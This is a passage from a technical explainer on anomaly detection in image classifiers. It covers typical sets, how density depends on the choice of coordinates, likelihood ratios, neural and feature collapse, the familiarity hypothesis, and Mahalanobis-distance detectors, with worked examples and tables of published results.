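which is greatest at r = √(d − 1), again about 55.4.

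For this source, the typical set contains the points where |‖x‖² − d| / 2 ≤ ε. With ε = 77, the set holds about 95% of samples and forms a thin shell between radii 54.0 and 56.8. The minimum-volume set that holds 95% of samples is a solid ball of radius 56.6. The ball includes the grey image and the rest of the region the shell encloses, but this region makes up only about 10⁻⁶² of the ball's volume, so leaving it out would barely reduce the volume.

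Most samples from the source lie in both the shell and the ball. Images with too little contrast lie in the part of the ball that the shell encloses, so only the ball contains them, and some anomalies may well be of this kind.

The disagreement depends on the number of dimensions, d. The log density of samples has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is about 39 here. The grey image's log density is 1,536 above the average, or about 39 standard deviations. In 10 dimensions, the centre's log density is only 2.2 standard deviations above the average. Gelman (2020), in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, simulated the 10-dimensional case and found that a typical set wide enough to hold 97% of samples also includes the centre.

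### Inputs that only some definitions reject

The table compares the definitions on four images, again for the source of grey static. The statistic for the tail probability is average brightness.

| Image | Log density, relative to the average sample | In the minimum-volume set (95%) | In the typical set (95%) | Ordinary average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of static | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
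| Plain grey | +1,536 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain lighter grey, every value equal to 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The sample with 10% more contrast | −323 | No | No | Yes |

The lighter grey image lies exactly √3072 from the centre, so its log density is exactly average and both sets include it, even though the source produces only static. A test of average brightness rejects it. The average of 3,072 independent values has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so this image's average of 1 is 55 standard deviations too high. But the same test fails to reject the plain grey image and the static with too much contrast.

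*StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for robotics, describes a typical sample by whether a set of statistics are all close to their expected values, rather than by its likelihood alone. Someone still has to choose which statistics to include. A detector that tested 100 independent statistics and rejected an input if any one fell in its most extreme 5% of values would reject over 99% of normal inputs. Rejecting only more extreme values would fix the false alarms but make each test less sensitive.

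The typical set is harder to define for photographs. In the static example, the log density is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so their fluctuations largely average out. They may not in photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other and some photographs are much simpler than others. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typical set is difficult to extend beyond simple cases, such as independent components, if samples must still concentrate in it.

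In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, the model's log densities for 50,000 ImageNet test images form a lopsided bell curve with a second peak. That peak consists of greyscale photographs, which the model assigns much higher densities than colour ones. A detector that accepted only images with log densities in a narrow band around the average would reject these photographs, although they are normal inputs. The densities are only the model's estimates, but a detector would have to rely on such estimates too.

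### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) would leave a problem, because density is probability per unit of volume and so depends on how one measures volume. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same result for two equivalent descriptions of an input. Classification meets this standard, since a perfect classifier can give a photograph the same label however it is encoded, as long as no information is lost.

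Density does not meet it. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. In more than one dimension, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to 1 cm, and the side length L has density 2L. We could describe each cube just as well by the area of a face, L², or by its volume, L³. Dividing 2L by the derivatives of L² and L³, which are 2L and 3L², gives a density of 1 for area and 2/(3L) for volume.

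| Side length | Density by side length | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.98 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.68 |

A detector that rejects the 5% of cubes with the lowest probability density will reject the smallest cubes (sides below 0.22) if it measures side length and the largest (sides above 0.97) if it measures volume. If it measures face area, all cubes have the same density, so density can't determine which to reject. The typical set doesn't help in that case either, because every cube's log density equals the average.

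Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can produce almost any ranking this way. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number, and define

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t) / s(t) dt

The slope of f is p(x)/s(x), so the density in the new coordinates is p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). For inputs with many dimensions, changing one coordinate this way is enough.

The problem remains even if the data must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve. In two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates always swaps the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The construction spreads the data evenly over a cube, then stretches the cube until a ball around the two points fits inside. It rotates the inside of the ball by half a turn, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the surface, then undoes the stretching and spreading.

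Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely contrive such coordinates deliberately, but they point out that pixel values already result from choices about sensors, processing and resolution that nobody made with anomaly detection in mind. In their example, an image consists almost entirely of near-black pixels, with about one white pixel in a thousand and one dark grey pixel in ten thousand. The white pixels stand out to the eye. But the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space, so both kinds have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey ones. The threshold is working correctly, since the dark grey pixels really are rarer, but density doesn't measure what a viewer notices.

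A stronger objection is that the source may be unable to produce the anomalies at all. A perfect model would then give them a density of zero, which no smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can make positive. Le Lan and Dinh report that Zhang and colleagues assumed this in work from the same year and therefore blamed detection failures on inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any amount of Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. This is true, but if there is very little noise, the density far from normal images is still tiny in pixel coordinates. Their result therefore does not rule out density working well in practice when the coordinates happen to suit the anomalies.

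A tail probability does not depend on the choice of coordinates if the statistic measures a property of the object itself. For example, 4% of the cubes have sides shorter than 0.2, whether we record their side lengths or their volumes. But choosing to look for small cubes rather than large ones requires a judgement about which cubes are suspicious.

### Comparing two sources

One can make that judgement explicit by specifying how the anomalies are distributed and computing the likelihood ratio:

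p(x | anomalous) / p(x)

The ratio between p(x), the density of normal inputs, and the density of a specified distribution of anomalies does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same derivative. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that puts a threshold on this ratio catches the most anomalies from the specified distribution among all detectors with the same false alarm rate.

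Suppose a faulty machine produces cubes whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a cube of side length L, the ratio of faulty to normal density is 1/(2L) when measured by side length. Measured by volume, it is 1/(3L²) divided by 2/(3L), which is also 1/(2L), so the smallest cubes are the most suspicious in both cases. If the faulty machine instead spreads its cubes evenly by volume, the ratio is 3L/2 in both coordinates and the largest cubes are the most suspicious.

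These are the same two rankings that the density thresholds gave. A density threshold is equivalent to a threshold on a likelihood ratio that assumes anomalies are spread evenly over the detector's coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh trace this interpretation to Christopher Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection. A density threshold therefore also relies on a guess about the anomalies, though the person who sets it may not realise this.

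Whether the plain grey image looks anomalous depends on the choice of anomaly distribution. If the anomalies are static with half the normal contrast, the logarithm of the ratio is about +2,129 for the grey image and −2,479 for a representative sample, so the grey image looks strongly anomalous. If they are static with twice the normal contrast, the values are −2,129 and −977, and the grey image looks even more normal than the sample.

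The ratio requires p(x | anomalous), which nobody knows for unforeseen anomalies. Researchers have used substitutes such as noisy versions of the training data or a much broader collection of images. A detector built on a substitute may miss anomalies that don't resemble it. A later section covers what can be guaranteed without assuming a distribution for anomalies.

### What a classifier would need

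A classifier learns likelihood ratios between the known classes, which is why a perfect classifier's labels don't depend on the coordinates used to represent the input. To judge typicality in the same way, it would need one more ratio, between all the known classes combined and some other source of inputs. Ordinary training includes no examples from another source, so the classifier can't learn that ratio.

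The other definitions also require information that the classifier doesn't have. A minimum-volume set or a typical set requires p(x), which cancels out of p(y|x). A tail probability requires a record of how some statistic varies over normal inputs. One could compile such a record after training, using only normal inputs, but minimizing cross-entropy doesn't require the network to keep one.

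## Which information about its inputs does a classifier discard?

A network trained to tell cats from dogs may have no feature that responds to wings, because wings never help it choose between the two labels. If an aeroplane produces the same features as some dog, a detector that relies only on those features cannot accept the dog and reject the aeroplane. The detector's performance therefore depends on which information about the input the features retain.

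### From input to features to logits

A classifier can discard information when it turns an input x into features, z = h(x), and when it turns those features into logits.

The training loss depends on the input x only through the logits. Two networks that give the same logits on every training image have the same loss, even if only one of them has a feature for wings. Cross-entropy neither rewards nor directly penalises such a feature, so a network may keep some irrelevant information because its starting weights passed it on.

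The information lost in the second step, when features become class probabilities, is easier to count. With K classes, softmax depends only on K − 1 differences between logits. ResNet-18's final layer takes 512 features, so with ten classes the probabilities depend on at most nine directions in feature space. The features can change along the other 503 directions without changing the probabilities. With two classes, such as cats and dogs, the probabilities depend on only one direction.

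Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single kind of image removes information from the features themselves. They divide an image into two independent parts: class features, which determine its label within the training set, and domain features, which mark it as an X-ray, say, rather than a drawing. They then assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

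The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much information a carries about b, and β sets the balance between the terms. If all the training images are X-rays, domain features carry no information about the label. Keeping them increases the first term without improving the second, so the best z contains no information about them. In the paper's example, a model labels the purple cartoon character Barney a dinosaur, ignoring his color.

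The proof assumes that training compresses the input as far as it can, but cross-entropy has no I(x; z) term. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice and that they did not measure the lost information directly.

Their experiments suggest that classifiers discard some of the information about their inputs, but not all of it. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as colon tissue, satellite photographs or playing cards. They used a third of the classes in each dataset as near anomalies, and images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, as far anomalies. The table shows average AUROC over ten datasets.

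| Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Distance to nearby training images, classifier's features | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| Distance to nearby training images, general-purpose features | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| General-purpose features first, then the classifier's | 0.758 | 0.992 |

The general-purpose features come from a DINOv2 network that Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune. These features separate other domains almost perfectly but do much worse on new classes from the same domain. The classifier's own features detect other domains better than its confidence does, so the classifier keeps some information about the domain in its features and loses it only when computing the probabilities. Some of that information may also be left over from the classifier's earlier training on ImageNet.

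### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps anomalies onto the same features as normal inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the anomalies are then as far from every class centre as the normal inputs, so any density fitted to the features is the same for both. In its experiment, the densities of normal inputs and anomalies overlapped for an ordinary network but not for one with a regularised feature space, which the next section covers. A lack of overlap rules out collapse, but overlap doesn't prove it, because different feature vectors can have the same density.

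*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses the term for an extreme case where the features take only a small number of values. Ordinary training pushes networks towards a similar state on their training images.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training images correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. They trained 480 networks, kept the one with the best test accuracy for each combination of three designs and seven image datasets, and found four related changes in these 21 networks:

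- The features of training images from the same class contract towards their average, the class centre.
- The class centres become equally long, measured from their common average, and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
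- The network's label increasingly matches the nearest class centre.

If the contraction were complete, a thousand photographs of dogs would all produce the same feature vector, which would hold no information about breed, pose or background. The contraction helps classification at least modestly. The median gain in test accuracy during this phase was 0.35 percentage points, and the networks also became harder to fool with small changes to images.

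Suppose three classes have fully collapsed, so that their centres form a triangle in feature space. An image at the first class centre gets logits of 4, −2 and −2, which give a softmax confidence of 99.5%. An anomaly in the middle of the triangle gets 33.3%, and one halfway between the middle and the first class centre gets logits of 2, −1 and −1 and a confidence of 90.9%. An anomaly directly above the first class centre, outside the plane of the triangle, still gets 99.5%, because the classifier's weights lie in that plane. A distance in feature space could reveal that anomaly, but nothing computed from the features could reveal one exactly at the class centre, because its features are the same as those of the training images in that class.

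Neural collapse therefore doesn't determine whether anomalies are detectable. It pulls training images of the same class together, but an anomaly may land on a class centre or elsewhere. Tight clusters could help by making anomalies outside them easier to notice. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites work in both directions. Haas and colleagues found that nearly collapsed features make anomalies harder to separate, while Liu and colleagues built a detector, NCI, that checks how well an input's features line up with the weights of its predicted class. In tests by Yang and colleagues, NCI had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on other domains (0.885 against 0.874) but a lower one on new classes (0.733 against 0.783), so using the collapsed geometry brought no consistent gain.

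The contraction is also weaker on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several settings, networks whose training features had collapsed further did worse on test images or when reused for other tasks. Collapse may hurt performance on other tasks by removing distinctions that the original labels didn't require. A detector may need those same distinctions.

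### Dogs on top of cats

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither score is the probability that the input came from a different source, and they think refining the scores cannot fix this.

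A ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. The features it then computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats when plotted in two dimensions. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

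A poor score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the 512 features might still distinguish cats from dogs in a direction that neither the plot nor the distance revealed.

### How much could any score recover?

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector that uses the features z can outperform the likelihood ratio p(z | anomalous) / p(z). Li and colleagues estimated this limit with an "oracle", a linear classifier. They trained it to separate the features of normal images from those of anomalies, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector cannot be trained this way, because examples of the anomalies it will encounter are not available during training.

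The irreducible error is defined as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC. This only approximates the lowest achievable error, because the oracle is linear and a classifier with a curved boundary might separate the two groups better.

The largest network tested, DINOv2, still had an irreducible error above 5% with ImageNet as the normal images and ImageNet-OOD as the anomalies. DINOv2 learned its features from internet-scale data without class labels, so training on labels can't be the only reason features lose information.

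All the practical detectors that Li and colleagues tried on these networks did worse than the oracle, often because they used too many features. The researchers repeated the Mahalanobis test with only the principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) that worked best for each set of anomalies. On four networks trained on ImageNet, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this almost closed the gap to the oracle. Much of the information was therefore present, but finding it required examples of the anomalies. Components selected for one set of anomalies could also make detection of others worse. For one transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals.

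A detector with features as good as DINOv2's could in principle separate most ImageNet-OOD images from normal ones, so this evidence does not show that classifiers cannot detect anomalies. But without examples of the anomalies, nobody knows which features to rely on, and features that work for one set of anomalies may fail on another.

### Missing features as a warning

Detectors based on logits nevertheless often do much better than chance. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that they succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph of a bus activates few of the features a network uses to recognise dogs or trains, so all its logits tend to be low. The largest logit can then serve as a score, with low values suggesting an anomaly.

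In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from the known classes activated about ten features above 1, while anomalies, which were images from the other four classes, activated only about six. The anomalies also clustered near the middle of feature space, away from the known classes, much like the anomaly in the middle of the triangle.

Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing activity came from the objects themselves or from their backgrounds. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and used seven others, including buses and cats, as anomalies. The photographs came from PASCAL, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. The researchers blurred only those pixels and measured how each feature's activity changed. They counted a feature as a presence feature if its average activity fell when the object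 was blurred, and as an absence feature if it rose.

For the anomaly with the lowest top logit, presence features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2 relative to their average contribution over known images of the predicted class. By the same comparison, absence features with negative weights lowered it by 1.1, and all other features that responded to the object lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 anomalies, presence features with positive weights explained almost all the variation in the score. For the anomalies that looked most normal, these features contributed more to the logit than in an average known image. Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the experiment may have missed features that respond only to shape.

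### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. They expected the largest logit to detect anomalies better than the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit gives more weight to the features relevant to its own class, while the distance weights features the same way for every class. All the anomalies in this AUROC table come from classes absent from training.

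| Normal images | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 classes | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier anomalies | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder anomalies | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The prediction held on every dataset, but it may not hold for other anomalies. Yang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as softmax confidence on new classes from the same domain (0.784 against 0.783) and clearly better on other domains (0.944 against 0.874). Features irrelevant to the predicted class seem to be more useful for detecting anomalies that are far from the training data.

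They also predicted that hiding a known object would make it look like an anomaly. When they blurred the known objects in the PASCAL photographs, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. This supports the hypothesis, but it is also a practical weakness, because a detector of this kind may reject a dog half hidden behind a fence.

The third prediction was that training on additional classes would help by giving the network richer features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, adding 80 auxiliary classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten. The anomalies came from ten further classes absent from training, and they still activated fewer features than the known classes did, so the richer features didn't make the network a detector of novelty. On the same network, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588.

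### What small weights suppress

The familiarity hypothesis doesn't explain what happens when an anomaly has the expected features plus some unexpected ones. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights hide the unexpected features, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. For example, a feature that matters for trucks usually gets a small weight in the cat logit because cats rarely activate it.

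Suppose a network has a feature for whiskers and another for wheels, with weights of 2 and 0.01 in the logit for "cat". A typical cat has activations of 4 and 0, so its logit is 8. A toy cat on wheels has activations of 4 and 5, so its logit is 8.05. The logits are almost identical, but the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors is only 0.62, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

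The COSTARR detector uses both kinds of information. For the predicted class, it joins the raw and weighted features into one vector and computes the cosine similarity between this vector and the average such vector over training images of that class. It then rescales this similarity and the largest logit to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. This requires no retraining.

For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared images of the class with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logit was only 9% lower for the unknown images (8.14 versus 8.96), while the average COSTARR score was 43% lower (0.37 versus 0.65).

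Detectors were compared by overall accuracy on known and unknown images, with the threshold fixed beforehand on other images. The table shows results for NINCO, a set of unknown images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet. PostMax, the previous leading method, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector.

| Network | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
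| ResNet-50 | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| Hiera-H | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

In the main comparison, COSTARR was the most accurate method on all five networks and all four sets of unknown images, sometimes by very little. PostMax works best when anomalies have longer feature vectors than normal images, which is the opposite of what Dietterich and Guyer describe. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern holds consistently, so a short feature vector is not a reliable sign of an anomaly.

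The experiments give stronger evidence that logits lose useful information than that small weights cause the loss. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested each kind of feature alone, using a measure that combines accuracy over many thresholds. On ResNet-50, raw features scored 0.681 and weighted features scored 0.365. On Hiera-H, the two were almost equal, at 0.809 and 0.807, while the largest logit alone scored 0.706. The weighted features already include any suppression by small weights, so much of the loss on that network may come from adding them into a single number, which hides how far each one departs from its usual value.

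### Features the network never learned

COSTARR could detect the wheels on the toy cat because the network had learned a feature for wheels from the trucks in its training data, but it could not detect wings if no feature responded to them. If an anomaly x′ and a normal input x have the same features, so that h(x′) = h(x), then any score s computed from those features is also the same, s(h(x′)) = s(h(x)). A better formula for the score would not help, and training on more normal images would not help unless it changed the features. An animal without whiskers and fur can be detected because the features for them stay inactive, but a cat with wings could produce the same features as an ordinary cat.

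Training on more classes or more varied images reduces the problem because the network learns more features. It might learn about wings from birds, for example. However, nobody can list every feature that future anomalies will have.

Dietterich and Guyer point out a more ordinary case in which novelty can't be detected from missing features. If a photograph shows a dog beside an unfamiliar machine, the dog activates all the familiar features, so the largest logit stays high and the machine goes undetected. They recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. They also suggest training a detector of generally interesting image content, so that a region that looks like an object but activates few known features would count as a possible novelty. Such a system would still rely on the absence of familiar features, but only within the region that contains the new object.

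## Can a Gaussian fitted to a network's features recognise anomalies?

A classifier's features hold information that its class probabilities leave out. To use it, one can fit a distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), to the features of the training images and flag any input whose features are improbable under it. The basic method requires no retraining and no examples of anomalies. It estimates the density of features rather than p(x), the density of inputs, which the classifier doesn't learn. It therefore misses an anomaly that has the same features as a normal image.

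### The method step by step

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the version that most later work builds on:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record its features z.
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from these differences for all classes together.
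4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

   D(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

5. Flag the input if D is above a threshold, which researchers usually set so that 95% of normal images pass.

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation against the usual spread of the features. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within a class, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A deviation of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 1 in the second adds 100.

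Pooling the classes gives a more stable estimate of Σ. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class but 1.3 million in total. Even a pooled estimate fails with too few examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a study of classifying written requests by purpose, reports poor detection with five examples per class and 60 in total. With 512 features and 60 examples, the estimate would have zero variance in at least 452 directions, so it would have no inverse. The pseudoinverse, the common substitute, ignores those directions, including any in which an anomaly stands out.

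### Why Gaussian features suit a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian with a result from classical statistics. Suppose the features of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and all classes share the covariance Σ. The logarithm of the density of class c is then, up to a constant,

−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, just as p(x) does. The remaining terms give

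p(y = c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z + b_c), with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log p(c)

which is exactly a softmax over weighted sums of the features. Gaussian classes with equal covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier.

The converse is false, because the cancelled term could have any other shape without changing the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

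They supported the assumption by labelling each image with the class whose mean was nearest, which was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a house-number dataset. But accuracy depends on where the boundaries between classes lie, which the cancelled term doesn't affect. The test shows that the means and the covariance place those boundaries well, and gives little information about how the features spread out around the means.

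### A confident label far from the data

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and the identity matrix as their shared covariance. The log-odds of the class with mean (3, 0) are 6 times the first feature. An input with features (3, 8) has log-odds of 18, so the classifier gives the other class a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹⁸), about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

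The squared distance from (3, 8) to the nearest mean is 8² = 64. Under the Gaussian model, the share of normal inputs at least this far from their class mean is e^(−64/2), or about 10⁻¹⁴. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs would be about 6, so the detector flags this input. An anomaly with features (3, 0) has a distance of zero, so the detector accepts it.

The same classes show why the converse fails. Suppose instead that the second feature is close to either 8 or −8, equally often in both classes. The log-odds are still 6 times the first feature, so the classifier doesn't change, but (3, 8) is now an ordinary input.

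With hundreds of features, almost no normal input lies close to its class mean, just as grey static almost never comes close to plain grey. But the detector flags only inputs far from the mean, so it rates an input exactly at the mean as the most normal.

### How well it works on current networks

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports the largest comparison of feature-based scores, on 44 networks trained to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows FPR@95 averaged over five sets of anomalies. The last three columns show variants explained in the following sections.

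| Network | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 27.0% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 35.0% | 27.8% | 25.8% | 30.8% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 25.7% | 30.8% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 67.8% | 52.0% |
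| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The first four networks in the table trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection before ImageNet itself, so they may have seen images similar to some of the anomalies.

The plain Mahalanobis distance accepts about 10 percentage points fewer anomalies than softmax confidence on average, but the results vary widely between networks. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and similar accuracy (80.9% and 78.7%), yet the distance misses half of the anomalies with one and nearly all of them with the other. Most of the anomaly sets contain a few images that show an ImageNet class, so some of the misses aren't failures. On NINCO, which avoids this overlap, ConvNeXtV2-L with Mahalanobis++ had the best result, missing 18.4% of the anomalies.

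The results in the 2018 paper look much better than these averages, partly because of smaller datasets and two additions to the method. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as anomalies. The table shows their detection rates converted to FPR@95.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN (softmax confidence with two adjustments) | 0.967 | 13.5% |
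| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With altered inputs | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The distance alone detected anomalies better than softmax confidence but clearly worse than ODIN. The first addition changes every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to the nearest class mean, then measures the distance again. In the experiments, this increased the difference between the distances of normal images and those of anomalies. The second takes a weighted sum of distances computed at several layers of the network.

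The method requires choosing the size of the pixel change and the weights of the layers. For their main results, Lee and colleagues chose them using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 anomalies of the same kind as in the test. They also tried a fairer procedure that replaced the anomalies with deliberately altered normal images. FPR@95 on house numbers then rose from 3.6% to 24% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 8% to 58% for one trained on CIFAR-100. These results are still better than those from softmax confidence, and they are closer to what a user who can't foresee the anomalies should expect.

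Choosing which layer to use is still difficult. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that early and late layers differ markedly in how well they separate normal images from anomalies, and that the difference depends on the dataset. It also notes that layer weights tuned on sample anomalies may work only for anomalies of that kind. Most later work uses only the last layer before the logits, which avoids the choice but loses any benefit from the earlier layers.

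### Real features are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein suspected that the distance works badly where its assumptions fail. To test this, they examined the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class follows a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, all its feature vectors should be about equally long, for the same reason that samples of grey static all lie at about the same distance from plain grey. The lengths for SwinV2-B varied far more, both within and between classes, and the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian along individual directions.

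The classes don't share a covariance either. If two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 25 along one direction, the pooled variance is 13. An input 10 units from the narrow class's mean is 10 of that class's standard deviations away and should be flagged, while an input 10 units from the wide class's mean is only 2 of that class's standard deviations away. Both get a squared distance of 100/13, or about 7.7, so no threshold can flag the first and accept the second.

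On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether or not they were anomalies. Many anomalies had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. These included single-colour images, which activate few features. Bitterwolf and colleagues had compiled 17 simple tests of this kind, most of which any detector ought to pass. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 10 of the tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on a network of the CLIP family.

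Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Normalisation discards a feature vector's length and keeps only its direction. With normalised features, the same two networks failed none of the 17 tests, and the variances of SwinV2-B's classes became more similar. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the rejected normal images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. ImageNet has about 50 test images per class, so rejecting 5% of them at random would affect roughly 900 classes. Normalisation improved the fit, but it was still noticeably inaccurate.

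Normalisation reduced FPR@95 on 41 of the 44 networks, by 7.6 points on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained with "augreg", which combines data augmentation with regularisation. Their feature lengths were already about as regular as a Gaussian predicts, so normalisation had little to correct. This is good evidence that the mismatch in lengths was the problem, since most of the networks that didn't improve had little mismatch.

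The choice of network still affects detection more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR@95 of 18.6% with a small transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and 72.9% with a ResNet-18.

### Subtracting what all images share

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses a different problem. Many features vary for reasons unrelated to the classes, and this variation adds noise to the distance. The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to its mean μ_0:

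R(z) = D(z) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

A feature that has the same mean and spread in every class, and varies independently of the others, contributes equally to both distances and cancels out. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, R is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that uses the broad Gaussian in place of the unknown distribution of anomalies.

In the example with two features, the broad Gaussian has a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 10 along the first feature and 1 along the second.

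| Features | Softmax confidence | Squared distance D | Relative distance R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 99.999998% | 0 | −0.9 |
| (3, 8) | 99.999998% | 64 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| (11, 0) | Practically 100% | 64 | 51.9 |

The relative distance still flags an input between the classes or far out along the first feature. But the second feature cancels out, so (3, 8) gets the same score as the centre of the class. This is an improvement if the second feature is noise, but the detector will miss anomalies that differ from normal data only in that feature.

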